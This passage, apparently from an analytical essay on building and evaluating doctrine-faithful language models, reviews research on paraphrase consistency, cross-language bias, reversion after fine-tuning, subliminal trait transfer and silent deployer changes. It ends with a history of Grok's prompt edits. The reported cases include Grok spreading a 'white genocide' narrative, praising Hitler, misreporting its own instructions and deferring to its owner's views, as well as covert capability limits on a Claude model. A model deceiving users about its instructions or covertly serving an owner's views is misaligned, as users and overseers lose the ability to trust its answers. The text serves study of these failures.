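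Marx, Engels and Lenin remained the party's canon throughout. Supporters of the October line could cite Lenin's attacks on the First World War as a fight between empires, and supporters of the other line could cite his defence of the Soviet state. A model trained on the canon could have generated arguments for either line, but could not have identified which was official in a given month.

### A frozen model or an updated one

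A doctrinal model that stays frozen falls behind an authority that still issues new teaching, as Magisterium AI did when it gave an outdated answer about blessings. A model of British communism frozen in September 1939 would have contradicted the party line within about a month. Updating the model keeps its answers current, but makes it faithful only to whoever chooses the updates. A party member who consulted an updated model that October would have learned the new line, but not whether it followed from Marx.

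Catholics could object that obeying a living authority is part of their doctrine, so a model that follows the pope's rulings is faithful to the doctrine, not to whoever updates the model. That is true if the updater only passes on what the authority has published, but in practice the updater also decides which documents to include, how soon to add them and how much weight to give each. For Magisterium AI, a private company makes those decisions, and Ang asks who is competent to make them. Gaps in the library can also bias answers unintentionally. Ang cites an academic's concern that the system would favour modern documents because it still lacked many older texts, including Latin ones.

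It would help if the model gave the date of the ruling behind each answer. If it replies that the death penalty is inadmissible "under the Catechism as revised in 2018", the user can see which ruling it follows and look for a later one. Dates don't help when a community disagrees about who holds authority, since each side would want its own updates. A frozen model is less of a problem for a tradition that recognises no living authority, although its members will still ask new questions that the texts don't address.

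### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

How well models extend a doctrine to new cases is partly an empirical question. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały (2025) tested this using the theories of two political philosophers. John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off most and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Robert Nozick held that any distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their holdings without violating anyone's rights.

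The researchers invented a world of sentient flat shapes in which shapes with fewer angles can more easily join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked seven models how Rawls, and then Nozick, would make this world just. A web search found nothing similar, so the models could not repeat a published answer.

The researchers first checked whether the models knew the philosophers' works, using perplexity:

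PPL = exp( average of −ln p over the tokens of a passage )

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. The four models that could be measured scored between 2.3 and 4.0 on a famous passage of Rawls and between 3.2 and 13.9 on one of Nozick. They scored between 140 and 260 on a colleague's random remark, so their training data evidently included both philosophers' work.

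They then graded the answers as they would grade students' essays. All seven models recalled Rawls's theory adequately, but the other grades varied:

| Model | Applied Rawls | Recalled Nozick | Applied Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Partly | No | No |
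| QwQ-32B-preview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Yes | Yes |

Models that knew a theory did not always apply it. Llama-3.3-70B predicted the famous Nozick passage well (perplexity 3.2) but then introduced a principle of non-discrimination that is not part of his theory. Claude recalled Rawls but proposed measures that were not specifically Rawlsian. Gemma-2-27B recalled Nozick poorly but applied his theory correctly. A quiz on a doctrine's contents could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model applies it.

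QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best. For Rawls, its reasoning included the option of letting shapes with few angles keep their advantage if the council then helped those with many. For Nozick, it correctly wrote that his theory concerns holdings and transactions more than access to office. It also wrote that it was "a bit stuck", which was fair because Nozick had not addressed the question.

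The study is small, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failures are weak evidence about current ones. The grading is also uncertain. Asghari and Biały gave Llama-3.1-8B full marks for applying Rawls, although they note that it misread the scenario and tried to help the shapes that already had the advantage. They graded against their own understanding of the theories and did not report how often two graders agreed. They acknowledge that scholars have read Rawls both as a defender of the American welfare state and as an ally of trickle-down economics, and a grader who held either reading might have marked the same answers differently.

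### Stress tests of written specifications

AI companies have their own version of a doctrine, the model specification. This document sets out how a company wants its models to behave, and developers use it in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents fail to settle.

Researchers took 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. One request asks for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson, which sets creativity against moral instruction. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the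 standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two.

At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios (roughly 73%), and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 (about 23%). The researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict, so these rates don't describe ordinary questions. The companies also train their models differently, so two models can disagree even if neither company's document is ambiguous.

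The five OpenAI models give better evidence because they share one published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it, though o3 was also one of the five models and so judged some of its own answers. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, at least one of the five answers failed or was doubtful in 23.9%, and all five in 1.1%. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly with one another, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. The researchers read such cases and found contradictions in the specification as well as passages open to several readings. For example, one principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information, and a request with a plausible research purpose can fall under both.

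Models that agreed with each other did not always comply with the specification either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach, because the specification tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. But the specification also requires factual accuracy, which could be used to defend the refusals.

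The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, but judges who flag answers at these rates would often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges flagged 40% of answers overall, so chance agreement is about 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

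In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while the judge Claude failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The researchers checked such disputes and attribute most of them to different readings of the specification, not to oversight. But all three judges were models, so the kappa of 0.42 doesn't measure how often qualified people would agree about the same document.

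### Measuring against human interpreters

When the texts do not settle a question, an evaluator cannot score a model's answer against them alone, but can measure how often the model agrees with qualified human interpreters. The evaluator should also report how often the interpreters agree with one another. For example, 78% agreement with canon lawyers is a good result if the lawyers agree with each other 80% of the time, but a poor one if they agree 97% of the time.

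For such a test, the imagined church might ask five of its elders to answer 200 new questions separately, without seeing the model's answers. They would choose between "yes", "no" and "the teaching leaves this open". The evaluator would ask the model each question several times and compare its answers with each elder's.

The elders' agreement with one another is a benchmark that a model can exceed. Suppose three elders split two to one on every question of interpretation. Two elders agree with each other a third of the time on average, but a model that always sides with the majority agrees with them two-thirds of the time. It would score higher than the elders while presenting every disputed question as settled. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for questions on which the elders agree and those on which they split, and should check whether the model reports the dispute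 when they split.

The choice of interpreters also affects the result. Five elders from one school will agree with one another more than a mixed panel would, and a model trained by that school will score higher with them. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state who the interpreters were, which school they belonged to and when they answered, since a later ruling could change the right answers.

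## How answers drift in use and after further training

If a model agrees with a panel of elders on 200 questions, the test shows agreement only for the evaluator's wording. Believers will ask the same questions in their own words, in other languages or an hour into a conversation, and the answers can differ even though the weights are the same. Builders also keep training a model after its launch, which changes the weights and can weaken its adherence to the doctrine or introduce changes nobody intended.

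### Ten wordings of one question

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer. They put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten slightly different openings, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". They set the temperature to zero so that the models always chose the most probable token, which ruled out random sampling as the cause of the differences. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the question asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Its answer switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did so on 14.

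Each model's general leaning was steadier. Both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass with every wording, although rewording alone could move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass. But people consult a doctrinal model about particular rules, so a steady general leaning is little help to them.

The answer format also affects what models say. The Political Compass has no neutral option, and most earlier studies had instructed models to pick a side. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of the ten models they tested never picked a side, and the model that did so most often still picked one on only 76% of propositions. In a sample of the answers that didn't pick a side, 63% argued for both. A forced choice would also rule out the imagined church's correct answer about travellers, which is that travellers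 may decide for themselves.

A simple consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same stance:

consistency = pairs with the same stance / all pairs

Ten wordings make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If seven replies from the church's model describe the Friday fast as compulsory and three describe it as voluntary, the seven make 21 matching pairs and the three make 3, so the score is 24 / 45, or 53%. A split of nine to one scores 80%. An even split scores 44%, the lowest score possible with two stances and ten wordings, so 53% is a poor result.

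Random sampling also lowers the score unless the evaluator sets the temperature to zero. A model that answers "compulsory" 90% of the time, whatever the wording, will score 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on average. The evaluator should also ask one wording ten times. If that gives about 82% and the ten different wordings give 53%, the wording probably makes a difference, though the evaluator needs several questions to be sure. A model can score 100% and still be unfaithful, since all ten answers may be "nightfall".

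### Larger models and disputed subjects

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and translations into four languages. Their measure compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely from one of two stances to the other.

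Models with 34 billion weights or more were at least about as consistent as the study's human participants. On related questions about one topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29, where a lower score means more consistent answers. Llama 3's score varied widely by topic, with about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones.

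The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on one small model and one that was already old, while Moore and colleagues' favourable result applies to large models. The measures also treat near-ties differently. If a new wording lowers the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49%, a model at temperature zero reverses its answer, which is what matters to a believer, even though its probabilities have hardly changed.

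Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3's chat version was about 60% less consistent within a topic than its base model, and most other pairs of chat and base models showed the same pattern. They could not find the cause because the companies had not published their fine-tuning data. They tested general chat training, so training on a doctrine might do better, but builders can't assume that fine-tuning makes answers more consistent.

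Researchers still use the Political Compass test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the test's fixed choices miss much of what a model would write freely, but defends it as a practical way to compare many models. It cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. That defence justifies using the test to study general leanings, but not to find out what a church's model teaches about fasting.

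### The same stance in a different tone

A model's tone can also change while its stance stays the same. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a study led from the Center for AI Safety, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity that blamed the religion and its institutions for many harms. It declined to write the same attack on Islam and instead offered criticism of particular laws, movements and interpretations. Neither answer states a preference between the religions, and a reader would notice the difference only by seeing both.

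The study covers 50 such pairs and uses two scores, both of which come from a language model acting as judge:

- **Sentiment consistency.** The judge reads the two answers in a pair together and gives one of three grades, depending on how far their rhetoric and framing differ.
- **Helpfulness consistency.** The judge reads each answer alone and gives one of three grades for how directly and fully it helps.

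A model that hedges on every subject does well on the first score and badly on the second, while a model that argues whatever it is told to argue does the reverse. The second score's name is slightly misleading, because the score averages single answers and never compares the two sides. A model that helps one side fully and the other not at all would get about the same score as one that half-helps both.

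Phan and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3-14B with about 500 prompts for each score. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a judge grades them, and training makes the better-graded answers more probable. For tone, the judge placed each answer between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and rewarded the midpoint. They multiplied this reward by a grade for helpfulness, so an evasive answer received a low reward even if it was balanced.

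| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers during training and GPT-5.5 graded the final test, so the model had not simply learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly. Qwen's score on a separate public test of even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. The topics are mostly American, and each test is a single question and answer. A model wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples, so if they are lopsided, the midpoint between them is too.

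In the paper, training to reduce political bias also made the model's policy preferences more centrist, and when the model had to trade off lives, it valued those of different racial groups more equally. These changes may be welcome, but they fall outside the trained task, as did the spread from economics answers to other subjects in GPT-4.1. The center's summary (CAIS, 2026), that training can reduce political bias "without changing what a model believes", does not quite match these results.

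A doctrinal model is supposed to favour its own doctrine, so equal treatment of rival views is the wrong goal for it. The pairing is still useful for questions that the doctrine leaves open. An evaluator could ask the imagined church's model to advise one traveller who wants to fast and another who does not. If it tells both that the choice is theirs but praises the first and merely tolerates the second, its stance is consistent but its tone favours fasting.

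### The language of the question

Churches and parties with members in many countries also have to consider that a model's answers may differ between languages. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that general models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and traced a likely cause in six studies.

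Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese authorities and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that share long passages with these articles. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched. That is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the scripted text.

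To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. Among other languages, the effect was largest in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and smaller in Korean. English answers shifted too.

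Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers compared languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language it was originally in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The gap was bigger for larger models. When a model judged the pairs, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable for 72.6% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with GPT-4o.

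The last study covers 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study alone has more innocent explanations. For example, people writing in Chinese may think better of China. But in the Llama experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text about the same events. The researchers also repeated the main comparisons on newer models when the article came out.

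The base model may therefore lean towards or against the doctrine before any doctrinal training, by an amount that depends on the language. A Chinese model of party doctrine starts with some of the doctrine in place. A Catholic model could pass every test in English and still give a different answer in a language where most of the web text about the Church comes from its opponents, or from one faction within it. An evaluator has to test each language separately, with questions checked by a competent speaker, because translation can change the doctrine.

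### Long conversations and users who disagree

Most chat software gives the model the whole conversation again with each new message, or as much of it as fits. The same question is therefore part of a much longer input on the thirtieth turn than on the first. If the system prompt has 500 words and the conversation has grown to 9,500, the standing instructions make up 5% of what the model reads. Their influence needn't shrink in proportion, but much more text now also affects the answer, including the model's own earlier replies. A model that has told a user that travellers are exempt from the fast will tend to build on that answer, because consistent continuations are common in its training text.

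Phan and colleagues describe how models also tend to adjust their answers to the user's apparent beliefs, which is called sycophancy. They point out that a user may reveal a political view while discussing something else, but their own tests were too short to catch the effect. Moore and colleagues also left out long conversations, and warned that these might shift a model's behaviour dramatically.

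Whether a doctrine is trained into the model or written in its prompt probably affects how long it lasts. In the experiments with implanted false claims, models held to claims learned from documents better under argument than to claims supplied in a prompt. A church that relies on a page of standing instructions should therefore expect a persistent sceptic to shift its model's answers more easily than if it had fine-tuned the model.

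Drift within a conversation is easy to measure. An evaluator can write one friendly conversation and one hostile one, and ask when the fast ends at the start and again after thirty turns, a hundred times at each point. If the model answers "sunset" 95 times at the start and 80 times after thirty turns, the drop is 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about nine, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The drift normally disappears in a new conversation because the weights have not changed, though some of it may carry over in products that remember earlier conversations.

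### Reversion after further training

Changes to the weights carry over to every user. A church might fine-tune its doctrinal model again to answer questions about parish opening hours, without intending to change the doctrine. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned first.

Their theory treats a model as having to fit several bodies of text at once. When new training disturbs it, the loss of fit to each body is inversely proportional to that body's size:

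size × loss of fit ≈ the same value for every body of text

If the general training text has a trillion words and the doctrine has 10 million, the model's fit to the doctrine would worsen about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the general text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. The derivation assumes that the model learns all the texts together, but in practice the doctrine comes after the general text and the parish data comes last, so the figure of 100,000 illustrates the theory and is not a forecast.

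Two sets of experiments support the general idea. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers take as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss could also be lower because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

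In the second set of experiments, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples had the best scores at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below those of models that had started with fewer such examples. The decline then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more general training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the same theory to explain why safety training is fragile.

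If this applies to doctrines, a church can't protect its teaching just by adding more examples of it. But the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the second set of examples directly contradicted the earlier ones, which questions about opening hours would not do. Still, Ji and colleagues cite other research in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened safety behaviour. Doctrinal answers could fade in the same way, returning to the base model's answer that travellers are exempt. The sensible precautions are to mix doctrinal examples into every later training set and to repeat the fidelity tests after each round.

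### Compressed weights and new base models

A deployer may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, which are about 0.13 apart if spaced evenly between −1 and 1. If fine-tuning on the doctrine raised a weight by 0.01, the weight would round to the same value as it would have before fine-tuning about 92% of the time, and to the next value up, 0.13 higher, the rest of the time. The average change across many weights is preserved, but the rounding error in each weight can be larger than the change from fine-tuning. Actual methods round more cleverly, but answers on which the model was nearly undecided may still flip, and a test of general ability might not include any of them.

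A builder who replaces the base model has to fine-tune again from the start, because a LoRA correction fits only the weights it was trained with. The same examples can affect the new model differently. For instance, economics answers that moved GPT-4.1 strongly to the right barely moved Gemma. With retrieval, the builder can keep the library, but the new model may interpret its passages differently.

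### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often have an old model write training examples for a new one, which can pass on the old model's mistakes. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait, suggest that checking the examples may not be enough to prevent this.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the original experiments, which Cloud and others had published in 2025. The procedure has four steps:

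1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards any output that contains anything else.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains on 10,000 of these lists.
4. The researchers ask the student in 50 different ways about its favourite animal, with 100 answers to each.

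Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on the numbers, although no reader could have found any reference to wolves in that data.

The effect depends on the training method and the system prompt. It varied with the rank of the LoRA correction, the number r that sets its size. For wolves it was absent at rank 2, peaked at 32 and fell to 22.0% at 256. It vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers was tested with the same system prompt it had in training, and with no prompt in the test the figure was 12.9%. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile, but an ordinary doctrinal project could meet both conditions, because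 LoRA is a common way to fine-tune and a deployer normally uses one system prompt throughout.

Later studies confirm subliminal learning but differ on its limits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found it for animals, actors and politicians, though unevenly, and found none in the model Ministral. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable each token in the training examples was for a model with the trait and for one without it. Five tokens per example accounted for about 70% of the total difference. That would explain an earlier finding that the transfer weakens when a few telling tokens are excluded from training.

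The original experiments found no transfer between models with different random starting weights, which suggested that a builder could avoid the problem by taking examples from an unrelated model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in their starting weights, training text, size and design. In those experiments, students could learn from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which carry far more information than finished text. An unrelated model is therefore probably still the safer source of written examples, but using one doesn't guarantee that nothing will transfer.

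*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the experiment most relevant to doctrinal models. A teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased ordinary prose, and strict checks kept only faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on them still picked up the preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference. A church that has its old model reword the catechism into 10,000 training examples could therefore pass on a leaning that appears in none of them, even if every example is orthodox. Nobody seems to have shown this for a religious or moral teaching, and a preference for dolphins is a much simpler trait. The paper suggests testing the model that writes the examples as well as the examples.

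Repeated training on a model's own answers would cause drift even without hidden signals. Suppose a model answers a question with "sunset" 90% of the time, writes 100 answers, and a successor learns exactly the proportions in that sample. If this is repeated, chance alone will typically move the figure by three percentage points in each generation and about nine after ten generations. The change is faster if the builder keeps only the most common answer to each question. If a model is split 55 to 45 on a disputed point, its successor will always give the majority answer and so present an open question as settled.

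### The case that values could last

All this drift comes from retraining, compressing or questioning a model, not from storing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the strongest case for permanence in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do the intellectual work people do, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. One of their examples is ensuring that people pay reverence to a particular religion.

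A model's weights can be stored almost without error for a very long time. Suppose a church keeps three copies of its model, compares them once a year and corrects each bit by majority vote. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance each year of an error in a given bit, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about three in a million. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so three copies would still leave hundreds of thousands of errors a year. Eleven copies would leave about one wrong bit in 19,000 years. Error-correcting codes can give the same protection with much less storage.

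Perfect storage preserves the model's behaviour, including its faults. Finnveden and colleagues deal separately with interpreting goals, aligning a system with that interpretation and verifying its loyalty, and they do not assume that storing the data is enough. They propose storing a whole mind that people could ask about situations nobody foresaw. This might be an emulated human brain or an AGI designed for the purpose, and they expect it to give mostly unambiguous judgements.

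That proposal replaces the problem of interpretation with a decision to accept whatever the stored mind answers. Members of a church with no living authority might agree to that, but Catholics could not, because they follow a living authority. The stored mind would also have to give the same judgement however people phrased the question. Current models often fail at this, and their answers can vary between languages. The language problem would grow over the centuries as the questioners' language moved away from the stored mind's. These failures don't refute the argument, which concerns much more capable systems, but they do show that keeping a model's bits identical doesn't guarantee identical judgements.

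The calculation with eleven copies also assumes that errors are independent, but deliberate changes are not. If one office holds all eleven copies and decides to grant travellers an exemption, it can alter every copy at once. The yearly comparison will then show no differences, and error correction will preserve the new ruling just as it preserved the old one. Copies protect a doctrine against its own custodians only if people who would object to the change hold some of them and can find out which copy is answering the public.

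## What a deployer can change without telling users

Most people use a model through an app or a website, so they cannot see which version is answering them or the instructions, filters, document search and routing that the deployer has set up around it. The deployer can change any of these between one question and the next. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that rules on AI mostly concern the model itself, while many changes happen in the surrounding system.

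### Layer by layer

Suppose an official at the imagined church wants its model to treat travellers as exempt from the Friday fast. The official could make this change in several ways.

Fine-tuning the model on examples of the exemption would probably make the answer firmer than an instruction would, but it could also change answers on other subjects. Users would see only the answers, and perhaps a new version number. Comparing the old and new weight files would reveal the change, but normally only the deployer has both. Compressing the weights also changes them. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, Abraham and Bucknall found that only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

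Adding a line to the system prompt would create the exemption within minutes, without changing the model's weights. The model's answers to direct questions could look the same as if it had been retrained. Some models repeat their system prompt when a user asks for it, and a few deployers publish theirs. But a model can misreport its prompt, so its account needs to be confirmed. The best evidence of a change is the deployer's edit history, if it shows who made each edit and when.

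With retrieval, the official could add to the library a letter granting the exemption. This would change answers about travellers but few others. Users have a fair chance of noticing, because the answer would probably cite the letter. If a deployer removes a document instead, users would notice only by comparing the references in new and old answers. Changing how the search program ranks documents can also alter answers, even though the list of documents stays the same.

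After a deployer adds a filter, users may get a refusal or a stock reply to questions the model used to answer. The effect can be small overall but large on a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with safeguards that refuse some requests. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, its overall score fell only to 74.92%, but its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Filters can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies default output filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can give different answers on the two services.

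Routing means sending a question to one of several models. Companies sometimes announce it. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a product from Elon Musk's xAI will pass some work to other companies' models. Without an announcement, a user might notice a change in style or speed, but no provider that Abraham and Bucknall examined states in its responses which route a request took.

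Routing some tasks to another model may also have little effect on an average score. On one set of tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, and an older model passed 17.6% of those that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, less than one point below Fable 5's own rate. If the combined rate is a simple average over tasks, about 15% of them went to the older model. The older model's lower pass rate may partly reflect harder tasks.

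Anthropic did not at first tell users about some of Fable 5's other limits. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made the safeguards visible to users by 11 June 2026.

Finally, a company may run different versions of a model, with different instructions, in its app and through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. Testers usually prefer the API because they can send thousands of questions through it automatically, while believers use the app. The church's model could therefore pass every test through the API while travellers using the app read that they are exempt.

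### Grok from February 2025 to October 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public posts on the social network X. Its political answers have changed several times, and outsiders have documented the changes unusually well, though Grok isn't a doctrinal model.

In February 2025, X users found the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left visible to users. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line after people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", and in this case he had a point, because users had found the change by reading the prompt.

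The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's replies to the same questions stayed softer than they had originally been, even after the reversal. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or an adjustment to the probabilities of certain words. When someone called for openness about these other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Random variation or new search results could also explain the difference, and users cannot tell from a published prompt which explanation is right.

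Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about a baseball player's salary and the name of a streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern that day, and two other outlets confirmed it. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt to dictate a particular response on a political topic. The company restored the old prompt, promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

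Grok's own explanations didn't help identify the cause because they contradicted each other. In several replies, it wrote that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real. When CNBC asked whether somebody had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no.

The published prompts could not have revealed the May change, because xAI started the archive only afterwards. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mainly technical instructions in the published versions and no sign of influence on content. Even an earlier archive might have missed the change, since an employee who can evade review may be able to evade publication too. Users noticed the change because it affected even answers to questions about baseball. They would have had much less reason to suspect anything if it had affected only answers about South Africa.

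On 6 or 7 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's prompt, telling it to assume that subjective views in the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users noticed more conservative answers, and that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI traced them to the new prompt within a day or two. Publication of the prompt probably helped.

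Late on 7 July, another update brought back a set of discarded instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, and xAI switched off its replies after 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI removed some of the instructions and looked at how the answers changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three instructions xAI blamed, including one not to fear offending politically correct people and one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so anyone relying on that archive would have missed it.

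A few days later, users found that the new Grok 4 often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok searched Musk's account for posts about the conflict. Users could see this because Grok displayed a log of its reasoning and searches. Its prompt instructed it to look for sources representing all sides and contained no instruction to search for Musk's views. Willison's explanation was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide for its answers.

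On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation and told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Users could see this fix in the published prompt, but not the problem it addressed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* discusses models that serve a particular person or group without telling users. It mentions a deployed model, almost certainly Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views. But if xAI's explanation is correct, nobody planned the behaviour, so it was not a covert alteration.

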